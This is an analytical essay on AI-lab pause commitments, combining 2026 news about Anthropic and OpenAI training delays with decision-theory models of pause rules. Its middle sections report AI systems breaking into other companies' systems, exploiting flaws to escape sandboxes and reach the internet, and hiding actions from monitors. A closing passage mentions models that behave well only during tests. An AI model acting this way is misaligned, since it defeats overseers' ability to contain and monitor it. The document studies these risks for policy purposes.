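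A few months later, an outside estimate came close to this definition. Anthropic had invited METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI systems, to examine internal data and interview staff. WPXI's *Anthropic delays the training of its latest AI model over safety concerns*, an Associated Press report, says that Anthropic was improving its models' performance on well-specified tasks about twice as fast as a year earlier, and that METR's researchers attributed much of the increase to help from AI. This does not show that Anthropic has crossed its threshold, because well-specified tasks cover only part of a model's abilities and the policy's baseline is not the previous year. But the estimate is close enough to the threshold that the trigger's wording, and Anthropic's reading of it, could decide whether a promise to delay takes effect.

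Outsiders may find it hard to tell whether a developer dropped a commitment because it learned something or is making an excuse. *Retroactive If-Then Commitments*, another LessWrong post, proposes that developers act as if they had written their commitments several years ago. Its example is a hypothetical commitment from 2020 to pause if AI showed what looked like deceptive or misaligned behavior, or pretended to be aligned. The post argues that models have since done these things or come close, so developers should pause now.

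The proposal resembles resolute choice, except that it binds developers to a plan they never adopted. Unlike someone making a real commitment in 2020, whoever writes the 2020 trigger today already knows which behavior has appeared and can choose the trigger to fit. Developers have also learned since 2020 how such behavior looks in practice, which might justify a different threshold. The post is more persuasive as a warning. If a developer once found a threshold alarming but finds it ordinary after reaching it, the developer should be able to point to the evidence that changed its view.

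### Pauses that developers carried out

Some pauses have gone ahead. At the Council on Foreign Relations event *CEO Speaker Series Dario Amodei Anthropic*, Amodei said that Anthropic had held back the first version of Claude for roughly six months because it was not sure of the model's safety properties. Anthropic did not yet have a scaling policy at the time.

In 2026 the pauses mostly followed incidents. In July, OpenAI disclosed that its AI had broken into the systems of the AI company Hugging Face, and Anthropic reported that Claude had hacked three organizations during evaluations. KTVU's *Anthropic CEO announces delay in training company's latest AI model* lists both incidents, along with later ones at Meta and Google. OpenAI and Anthropic each paused some of their training that summer and resumed most of it.

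OpenAI paused again in September, after a research model exploited a configuration error to get limited access to the internet. It stopped training its most capable models and had teams of AI agents try to break out of their restricted environments. The Tribune's *OpenAI resumes frontier AI model training after 11-day pause over security concerns* quotes the company's account, in which the agents found unknown flaws in open-source software and mistakes in OpenAI's own services, and used them to escape, move between systems and reach the live internet. OpenAI fixed the flaws, tightened its network restrictions, and improved its monitoring and its ability to shut systems down. On October 1, after 11 days, it resumed reinforcement learning, which is training by trial and reward. It announced this on October 23.

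Ending a pause is not a reversal if the plan was to pause until the repairs were done. By OpenAI's account, that was the plan, and the repairs are ordinary new evidence. It is less clear who checked them. OpenAI said it had found no route to the internet that agents could "trivially exploit" while hiding from its monitors, so routes that take more effort may remain. The Straits Times' *OpenAI resumes frontier AI training after security overhaul* (2026) reports that METR and Redwood Research, another safety organization, had found weaknesses in OpenAI's internal systems in a review earlier in the year. One would have let agents hide hundreds of their actions from monitoring. OpenAI told the two organizations that it had patched all the weaknesses affecting its production safeguards, but they had not verified this.

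OpenAI also halted the rollout of a new model, GPT-6.1 Astra, on September 28 after its researchers raised safety concerns.

Anthropic's latest delay was not a response to any incident, according to Amodei. On November 30, 2026, he announced that the company had put off the pretraining of its next model, the first and largest stage of training, by at least six weeks, from November to January. StanislavKrym (2026), in *Amodei Declares That Pretraining Is Paused For Six Weeks*, reproduces his explanation. Anthropic had decided to require a higher standard of alignment and security than it had at the time, and wanted to protect the model's weights, the numbers that make up a trained model, from theft. He called six weeks a substantial delay, since the leading American companies are rarely more than a few months apart. (Scripps News' *Anthropic is pausing the release of advanced AI models to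 improve safety* says that general releases of new advanced models have stopped too, but the passage by Amodei concerns only pretraining.)

So Anthropic, which withdrew its pledge in February, carried out a delay in November that its policy does not appear to have required. Amodei did not say that either of the situations in the policy had arisen. Version 3.1, from April, had made explicit that Anthropic could pause whenever it thought fit. The company still paused under a weaker promise, but a pause that depends on its judgement gives outsiders less to rely on beforehand.

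The delay also affects how much a pause costs. *Anthropic's pause is the most expensive alarm*, an earlier LessWrong post, describes a hypothetical case in which Anthropic has a two-month lead and its safety researchers find several of their arguments for a model's safety failing at once. Its policy then requires a delay. In this scenario, Anthropic would lose perhaps $2 billion of its value each day, and the pressure would push it toward the cheapest available fix.

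Investors did not punish Anthropic for the November announcement. Nolan (2026), in *Anthropic hits pause on the release of its next AI model*, reports that the shares, which had been trading for less than two weeks, rose about 7% when the market opened, and WPXI reports that they closed up 15.9%. This is weak evidence about the case in the post. Anthropic announced a short delay without any sign of danger, whereas the post describes a stop of unknown length after the safety case for a model has collapsed. Rumors that Anthropic had made a breakthrough in defeating encryption were also circulating that weekend, so the rise may have had little to do with the delay.

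In the same essay, Amodei calls for laws that would block every company from training or deploying models that pass certain capability thresholds without matching improvements in safety. Anthropic once promised to follow roughly this rule on its own, but no longer does. A developer that gave up its pledge only because of its rivals should want a rule that binds them too, so the proposal is consistent with the reasons Anthropic gave in February. Amodei still considers a complete stop to AI development "infeasible and undesirable", but he writes that Anthropic would stop if it ever came to believe that AI could not be built safely.

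That last sentence is a conditional pause commitment, triggered by a change of belief. *On Dario's Second Pacing the Frontier Essay*, by thezvi, objects that Amodei doesn't explain how Anthropic would find out that it should stop. The delay to January is also conditional. According to Daily Sabah's *Anthropic delays next AI model by at least 6 weeks*, Anthropic will extend the delay if it is not satisfied with its progress on safety and security by then. In his account of the delay, Amodei gives no measurable standard for being satisfied. If pretraining begins in January, outsiders will have trouble telling whether the safeguards met the standard Anthropic had in mind in November or Anthropic lowered the standard.

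## How could a pause rule be written to survive review?

A pause rule survives review if the developer still pauses when the condition is met, even after someone reopens the question. Economists have begun to model AI development in stages, with regulators who set limits before they know how dangerous the technology is. Most of these models avoid reversals without solving the problem, because they either forbid review or give the regulator a single probability distribution.

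### Rules that a regulator sets once

*Safety Research and the Allocation of Frontier Compute* (Gan, 2026) uses minimax regret to choose a rule for dividing a lab's computing power. Its scenario takes its numbers from the AI Futures Project, which forecasts AI development. Over 18 months, AI advances from automating software engineering to outperforming the best human experts, with a 75% chance that people permanently lose control of it. The lab normally puts 50% of its computing power into making AI more capable, 5% into safety research and 45% into serving customers. A regulator wants to lower the chance of catastrophe, but may not reduce service to customers by more than a set amount or delay any advance by more than 12 months.

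The regulator doesn't know how safety research works. Gan considers 13 possibilities, which differ in how productive the research is, how well its results carry over to stronger models, and whether it also makes AI more capable. The regulator picks shares once and can never change them. The regret of a choice is the extra probability of catastrophe compared with the best fixed shares an informed regulator could have picked.

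With the smallest customer budget Gan tests, if customers can use all the computing power freed at the end, the regulator raises the safety share to 14.5%, which leaves less for customers. The largest regret is then 5.9 percentage points. Across all the budgets and assumptions, the largest regret ranges from about 4.8 to 8.4 points. It never exceeds 0.28 points in the ten cases where safety research does not make AI more capable, so committing early loses little in those cases.

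Such *capability spillovers* make early commitment a disadvantage because they change how large a safety share the regulator can require. If safety research also speeds up capability research, raising the safety share causes less delay and costs customers less than it otherwise would. A regulator who knew this would require a larger share. A regulator who must commit in advance can't, because that share would break the limits if there were no spillover. In the case with the 5.9-point regret, knowing whether spillovers exist would cut the regret to zero, while knowing whether safety research is unproductive would not reduce it.

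No reversal can occur in this model because nobody reviews the rule. If the regulator could review it after learning that spillovers exist, it would raise the safety share. But it could have planned for that from the start, with a rule that raises the share if tests show a spillover. The low regrets are also weak evidence of safety. In one of the cases where danger continues after the 18 months, the chosen rule has almost no regret because no available rule does much better, yet it still leaves a 99% chance of catastrophe.

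Gan (2026), in *Risk Ceilings and Development Deadlines*, asks when a regulator can promise both that the monthly risk of catastrophe will stay below a ceiling and that no advance will arrive more than 12 months late. The regulator again commits once, but both promises must hold in every case it can't rule out, a criterion closer to maximin than to regret. In the scenario, the last model would be about 57 times too dangerous without further safety research. Bringing it under the ceiling means halving the danger about 5.8 times. If the lab did only safety research, each halving would take 2.9 months, and the whole reduction would take about 17 of the 30 months available.

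This fails if safety research is less than 0.57 times as productive as Gan's central estimate. Below that level, no rule lets a developer both pause until its models are safe and stay within a year of its rivals. If productivity is at least 0.69 times the estimate, a simple rule works: the lab does only safety research for a year, then resumes development at its former pace. A developer that makes both promises therefore needs evidence about how productive safety research is. Without that evidence, it should write down which promise takes priority, or the choice may have to be made at the first review.

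### Rules that allow for revision

*Technology Speed Limits* (Koh and Sanguanmoo, 2026) models a regulator that can revise its policy. In each period, a firm chooses how far to scale up a technology and can't scale it back down. The firm and the regulator both learn about the technology's dangers as it grows and as time passes, but the firm may learn more. The firm also gives more weight to large gains, or less to harm, than society does. The regulator doesn't know what the firm will learn or exactly what the firm wants, so it looks for the policy with the best worst-case result.

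One such policy is a cap on how far the firm may scale up in each period. The regulator sets the cap at the level it would choose if it controlled the technology itself, and adjusts the cap as it learns. No policy can guarantee more than this, because the firm may turn out to know nothing that the regulator doesn't. If the firm stays below the cap, it has presumably seen a reason for caution. Since the firm is less cautious than the regulator, the regulator also gains from that restraint.

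Koh and Sanguanmoo prove that if there are finitely many levels of the technology, this adaptive cap is the only policy with their worst-case guarantee that is also *time-consistent*. By this they mean that at no point could the regulator switch to another policy that would do at least as well against every possible firm and better against some. They list three ways in which other policies can fail:

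- The firm may change its behavior to influence later policy.
- The regulator may rule out some kinds of firm that it had prepared for.
- It may lose its reason to follow through once the technology has grown.

The worst case in this result concerns only the firm. The regulator has a single prior about whether the technology is harmful and maximizes expected utility with respect to that harm, so the result does not show that worst-case planning about harm is safe from reversal. If the regulator controlled the technology directly, the algebra for Bayesian planners would guarantee that it never reversed its plan. But if it instead had models A and B of the earlier safety test, and no grounds for choosing between them, it could plan a strict cap in case of an alarm and then want to lift the cap when the alarm sounded.

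*Agreements Have a Clock* (Gan, 2026) models two countries that agree to pause but can each secretly break the agreement. Both maximize expected payoffs, and each chooses again if monitors catch the other cheating. A country's threat to restart development is credible only if restarting would then be its better choice. In Gan's example, restarting recovers strategic control worth 1.2 and adds 0.8 in spending and risk, so the country restarts.

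Monitoring doesn't have to be very reliable to deter cheating. Gan assumes that each country gets a payoff of 2.5 if both comply, 3.2 if it cheats and the other doesn't respond, and 1.0 if it cheats and the other restarts in time. With these payoffs, a 32% chance of being caught in time is enough to make cheating no better than complying. But computing power keeps growing during the pause. The trailing country would need 12 months to catch up at the start and only 5.7 months after two years, so monitors have less time to detect cheating. After 18.9 months in this example, enough monitoring would cost more than the pause is worth. Terms that work at the start may therefore fail later even if nobody has cheated.

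### Does minimax regret rule out a pause?

*Why I Think Pause is Impossible*, a post on the forum LessWrong, argues that no rational government or company can choose to pause. One of its arguments uses minimax regret. A country that pauses may lose permanent control to a rival that secretly continued, while a country that breaks the pause risks only being caught and punished. The post concludes that breaking the pause is better because its largest possible regret is much smaller.

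The following payoffs give the argument a small example. Getting caught costs 20.

| | Rival keeps the pause | Rival cheats | Largest regret |
|---|---|---|---|
| Pause | 60 | 0 | 50 |
| Build | 40 | 50 | 20 |

The post is right that minimax regret selects building. But it is wrong that pausing is "robustly dominated", because pausing is better if the rival keeps the pause and would detect cheating.

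In the table, the country decides only once. If it can watch its rival and change course, it can also plan to pause, then restart if it catches the rival cheating. Suppose a timely restart is worth 45, slightly less than building from the beginning.

| Plan | Rival keeps the pause | Rival cheats and is caught in time | Rival cheats and is not caught in time | Largest regret |
|---|---|---|---|---|
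| Pause whatever happens | 60 | 0 | 0 | 50 |
| Pause, restart if the rival is caught | 60 | 45 | 0 | 50 |
| Build now | 40 | 50 | 50 | 20 |

Plain minimax regret still selects building, because it ignores the probability that a cheating rival escapes notice. Suppose the country can estimate that probability and has two models. In one, the rival keeps the pause. In the other, the rival cheats, and monitors catch it in time with probability 0.7. The conditional pause then has a worst expected regret of 0.7 × 5 + 0.3 × 50 = 18.5, compared with 20 for building now, so minimax expected regret selects the conditional pause. It would do so whenever the chance of missing the cheating was below one third.

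Higher stakes require better monitoring. If losing to a cheating rival carried a regret of 1,000 instead of 50, the chance of missing the cheating would have to be below about 1.5%. The post says that the stakes are astronomically large and that no monitoring can tell honest research from secret cheating. If both claims are right, the conditional pause fails. Yet the post also says that, under minimax regret, pausing loses even if countries can verify it. The staged tree shows that this argument depends on verification being unreliable. The post also assumes that monitoring cannot influence whether the rival cheats, whereas in Gan's model monitoring deters cheating.

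The regrets also depend on which states the table includes. A reader replied to the post that AI systems might be the winners, in which case the country that builds also loses. If the table included that state, building could have as much regret as pausing. The author answered that the prize would then be a gamble, that verification would be just as hard, and that a pause would leave AI development to the most reckless cheats.

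The conditional pause must still survive a review when the monitors have found nothing. Suppose the country has paused, and the monitors have found no cheating by the time any detection would have occurred. Under the suspicious model, the rival must have cheated without being caught, so with prior-by-prior updating the worst expected regret of staying paused rises to 50, while that of building stays at 20. The country therefore drops the pause because the monitors found nothing, even though this result was at least three times as likely under the trusting model as under the suspicious one. Likelihood updating gives the suspicious model a weight of 0.3, which lowers the 50 to 15, below the 20 for building, and so preserves the pause.

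### When the review uses new models

A review can also undo a pause by replacing the models behind it. *The Price of Relearning* (Yan, 2026) gives an example with two states, one good and one bad. A risky action earns 1 in the good state and loses 1 in the bad one, while a safe action earns 0.3 in either. The planner thinks the chance of the good state is between 0.3 and 0.7, and scores each action by its lowest expected payoff over that range rather than by regret. She then receives a favorable signal, which has a 0.8 chance of appearing in the good state and a 0.2 chance in the bad one.

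If she updates every model in her range, the chance of the good state is now between about 0.632 and 0.903. The risky action's lowest expected payoff is 0.632 − 0.368, or about 0.263, so she prefers the safe action. That was also her best plan before the signal, when always playing safe was worth 0.3 and taking the risk after a favorable signal was worth 0.286.

Suppose her analysts instead draw a new range, 0.7 to 0.9, around their current best estimate of 0.8. The risky action's lowest expected payoff is then 0.4, so she takes the risk. If the safe action is to stay paused, the pause ends. The signal and the payoffs are the same in both cases, and neither calculation contains a mistake, but the analysts have replaced the standard by which she judged the plan.

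### Four provisions for a pause rule

The next table shows the results of testing four provisions, one at a time, on worked examples in which the developer drops a planned pause. The examples are the three-plan case (where the early pause is no longer open), the alarm with models A and B, the alarm under the Hurwicz rule, and Yan's rebuilt range.

| Provision | Three plans | Alarm, models A and B | Alarm, Hurwicz rule | Rebuilt range |
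|---|---|---|---|---|
| The review still counts forgone options | Kept | Dropped | Dropped | Dropped |
| The rule fixes the models and how their weights change | Dropped | Kept | Dropped | Kept |
| An outside body decides whether the condition is met | Kept | Kept | Kept | Kept |
| Permission to continue expires, but the developer can renew it | Dropped | Dropped | Dropped | Dropped |

A rule could require the review to use the list of plans from the day the developer adopted the rule, including plans that are no longer available. This works in the three-plan case, but the rule must also keep the payoffs on that list unchanged. If the review lowered the value of an early pause in the hard state from 60 to 35, the largest regrets would be 40 for pausing and 35 for building through, and the developer would drop the pause. Nobody could check the new figure, because the early pause never happened,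 so a developer that wants to continue could easily change the review's result.

The provision does nothing in the other cases, since the developer there hasn't lost an option that matters.

Before the test, a developer can publish its models, their starting weights and the method for updating them. The review can then add evidence but cannot change the range of models. In Yan's example, this alone preserves the safe action. With models A and B, the developer must also carry the weights forward, updating them by likelihood.

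A developer that never lets anyone rebuild its models may learn more slowly, because it gives up some of what statisticians could tell it. Updating a range model by model moves the logarithm of the odds by the same amount for every model. In Yan's example, the two ends of the range stay about 1.69 apart on that scale, while the rebuilt range is only 1.35 wide. Yan proves that, under certain conditions, a range of several models can't always match its own Bayesian update and also close in on a single probability between 0 and 1. The developer could allow rebuilding for later decisions but keep using the old models for a pause that is already due.

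**Giving the decision to an outside body** preserves the pause in all four cases, provided that the body answers a question of fact, such as whether the alarm sounded. If the body can reconsider whether pausing is best, and uses the developer's own rule to do so, it will reach the same answer as the developer.

When the developer makes its plan, it has reason to let such an outside body enforce the pause. Under the Hurwicz rule with α = 0.5, the conditional pause scores 60 and pausing now scores 55, so a developer that foresees its own reversal would give up as many as 5 points in every state to get that enforcement. As with any binding device, this works only if the developer hands over the decision no later than the step that makes the pause necessary.

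Whether a pause rule survives review depends largely on what the outside body can observe. Gan notes that a ceiling on risk requires assessors to judge the risk itself, while a full pause only requires them to check that nobody is using computing power to train or improve models. The second check leaves less room for argument. Rules in between are harder to check. A limit on capability research, for example, requires telling it apart from safety research, and some work is both.

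The voluntary accord that six AI and chip companies signed at the White House in September 2026 provides for independent auditors, but Gan points out that it sets no amount of computing power for safety research. Labs also don't keep the records that auditors would need to check what share of computing power goes to safety. Anthropic's estimate that about 6% of its research computing power went to safety relied on approximate labels for a single week.

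**Letting permission expire.** This provision requires the developer to stop on a set date unless someone renews its permission. The cap in Koh and Sanguanmoo's model is similar, since a firm that reaches it must wait for the regulator to raise it. With expiry, the developer must stop if a review is late or can't reach a decision. But expiry does not change the ranking of the plans, so a developer that renews its own permission will do so in all four examples. Expiry helps only if an outside body must agree to the renewal, or if the developer must meet a standard it wrote down earlier.

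Stopping by default also has a drawback. Suppose the developer has built its system and the chance that alignment is hard, given the evidence, is 0.3. In the three-plan case, building through is then worth 70 and pausing is worth 51. If permission lapses only because the reviewers are late, the developer loses 19 points with no gain in safety.

A pause can also expire. Anthropic's delay to January, for instance, will end unless the company extends it, so the burden falls on whoever wants to stay paused. An end date can also be useful in an agreement between rivals. In Gan's example, the parties would do well to set new terms before month 18.9, since a promise to pause for three years on the original terms would not hold.

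A developer that uses regret could combine fixed models with a fixed list of plans, and would then need the outside body mainly to confirm the facts. Neither of these provisions helps a developer that uses the Hurwicz rule, so it must either be resolute or have someone else enforce the pause.

### States that nobody listed

All of these provisions tie the developer to what it knew when it made the plan. That is a mistake if the evidence reveals a state that was not on the list. Suppose the developer in the three-plan case has built its system and is about to pause when it learns that a careless rival may be close behind, which it had not considered.

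| Plan | Alignment hard | Alignment easy | Careless rival close behind | Largest regret |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Pause now | 60 | 45 | −20 | 70 |
| Build then pause | 30 | 60 | −40 | 90 |
| Build through | 0 | 100 | 50 | 60 |

"Build then pause" used to have the smallest maximum regret, but now it has the largest. If the rival is close behind, a developer bound by its promise gets −40 when it could have had 50. Dropping the pause here would not count as a reversal, because the plan never covered this state.

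The more often such surprises occur, the more this should worry a developer. Suppose the developer assigns a fixed probability to a surprise of exactly this kind but has no probabilities for the two original states. Under minimax expected regret, the binding promise remains the best plan as long as that probability is below about 18%. Nobody can list an unforeseen state in advance, but a developer might roughly estimate the probability from how often its earlier reviews turned up something important that it had not expected.

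An escape clause for new states would reduce this disadvantage, but a developer that wants to continue could abuse it, because it can nearly always point to some new circumstance. One safeguard is to repeat the original comparison with the new state added and every forgone option still included. In the example with the careless rival, "build through" ranks first in that comparison, so the developer has a good reason to drop the pause.

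Suppose instead that the new state is less threatening, and the three plans earn 50, 40 and 75 in it. The largest regrets on the full list are then 55, 40 and 60, so "build then pause" still has the smallest and the pause stands. If the review compared only the two remaining plans, the largest regrets would be 40 for pausing and 30 for building through. The developer would then drop the pause because an option was missing from the comparison, but might blame the new state.

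The test still depends on the payoffs someone assigns to the new state. Both rules are sensitive to extreme payoffs, however unlikely. In the Hurwicz example, adding one imagined state in which continuing after an alarm earns 200 would raise the score for continuing from 30 to 100. A single imagined disaster can also change a comparison of regrets. Whoever proposes a new state should therefore not also decide whether the evidence supports it.

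Surprises can also make a pause necessary when the rule does not require one. If a system has learned to behave well only during tests, the alarm may never sound, and a developer that pauses only on an alarm will continue. A rule can let the developer pause for unforeseen reasons, as Anthropic's policy does, and still require outside consent to continue despite a trigger. This makes mistaken pauses more likely. With a careless rival close behind, such a mistake could lose 90 points, so the outside body would need to rule on a new state before the rival caught up.
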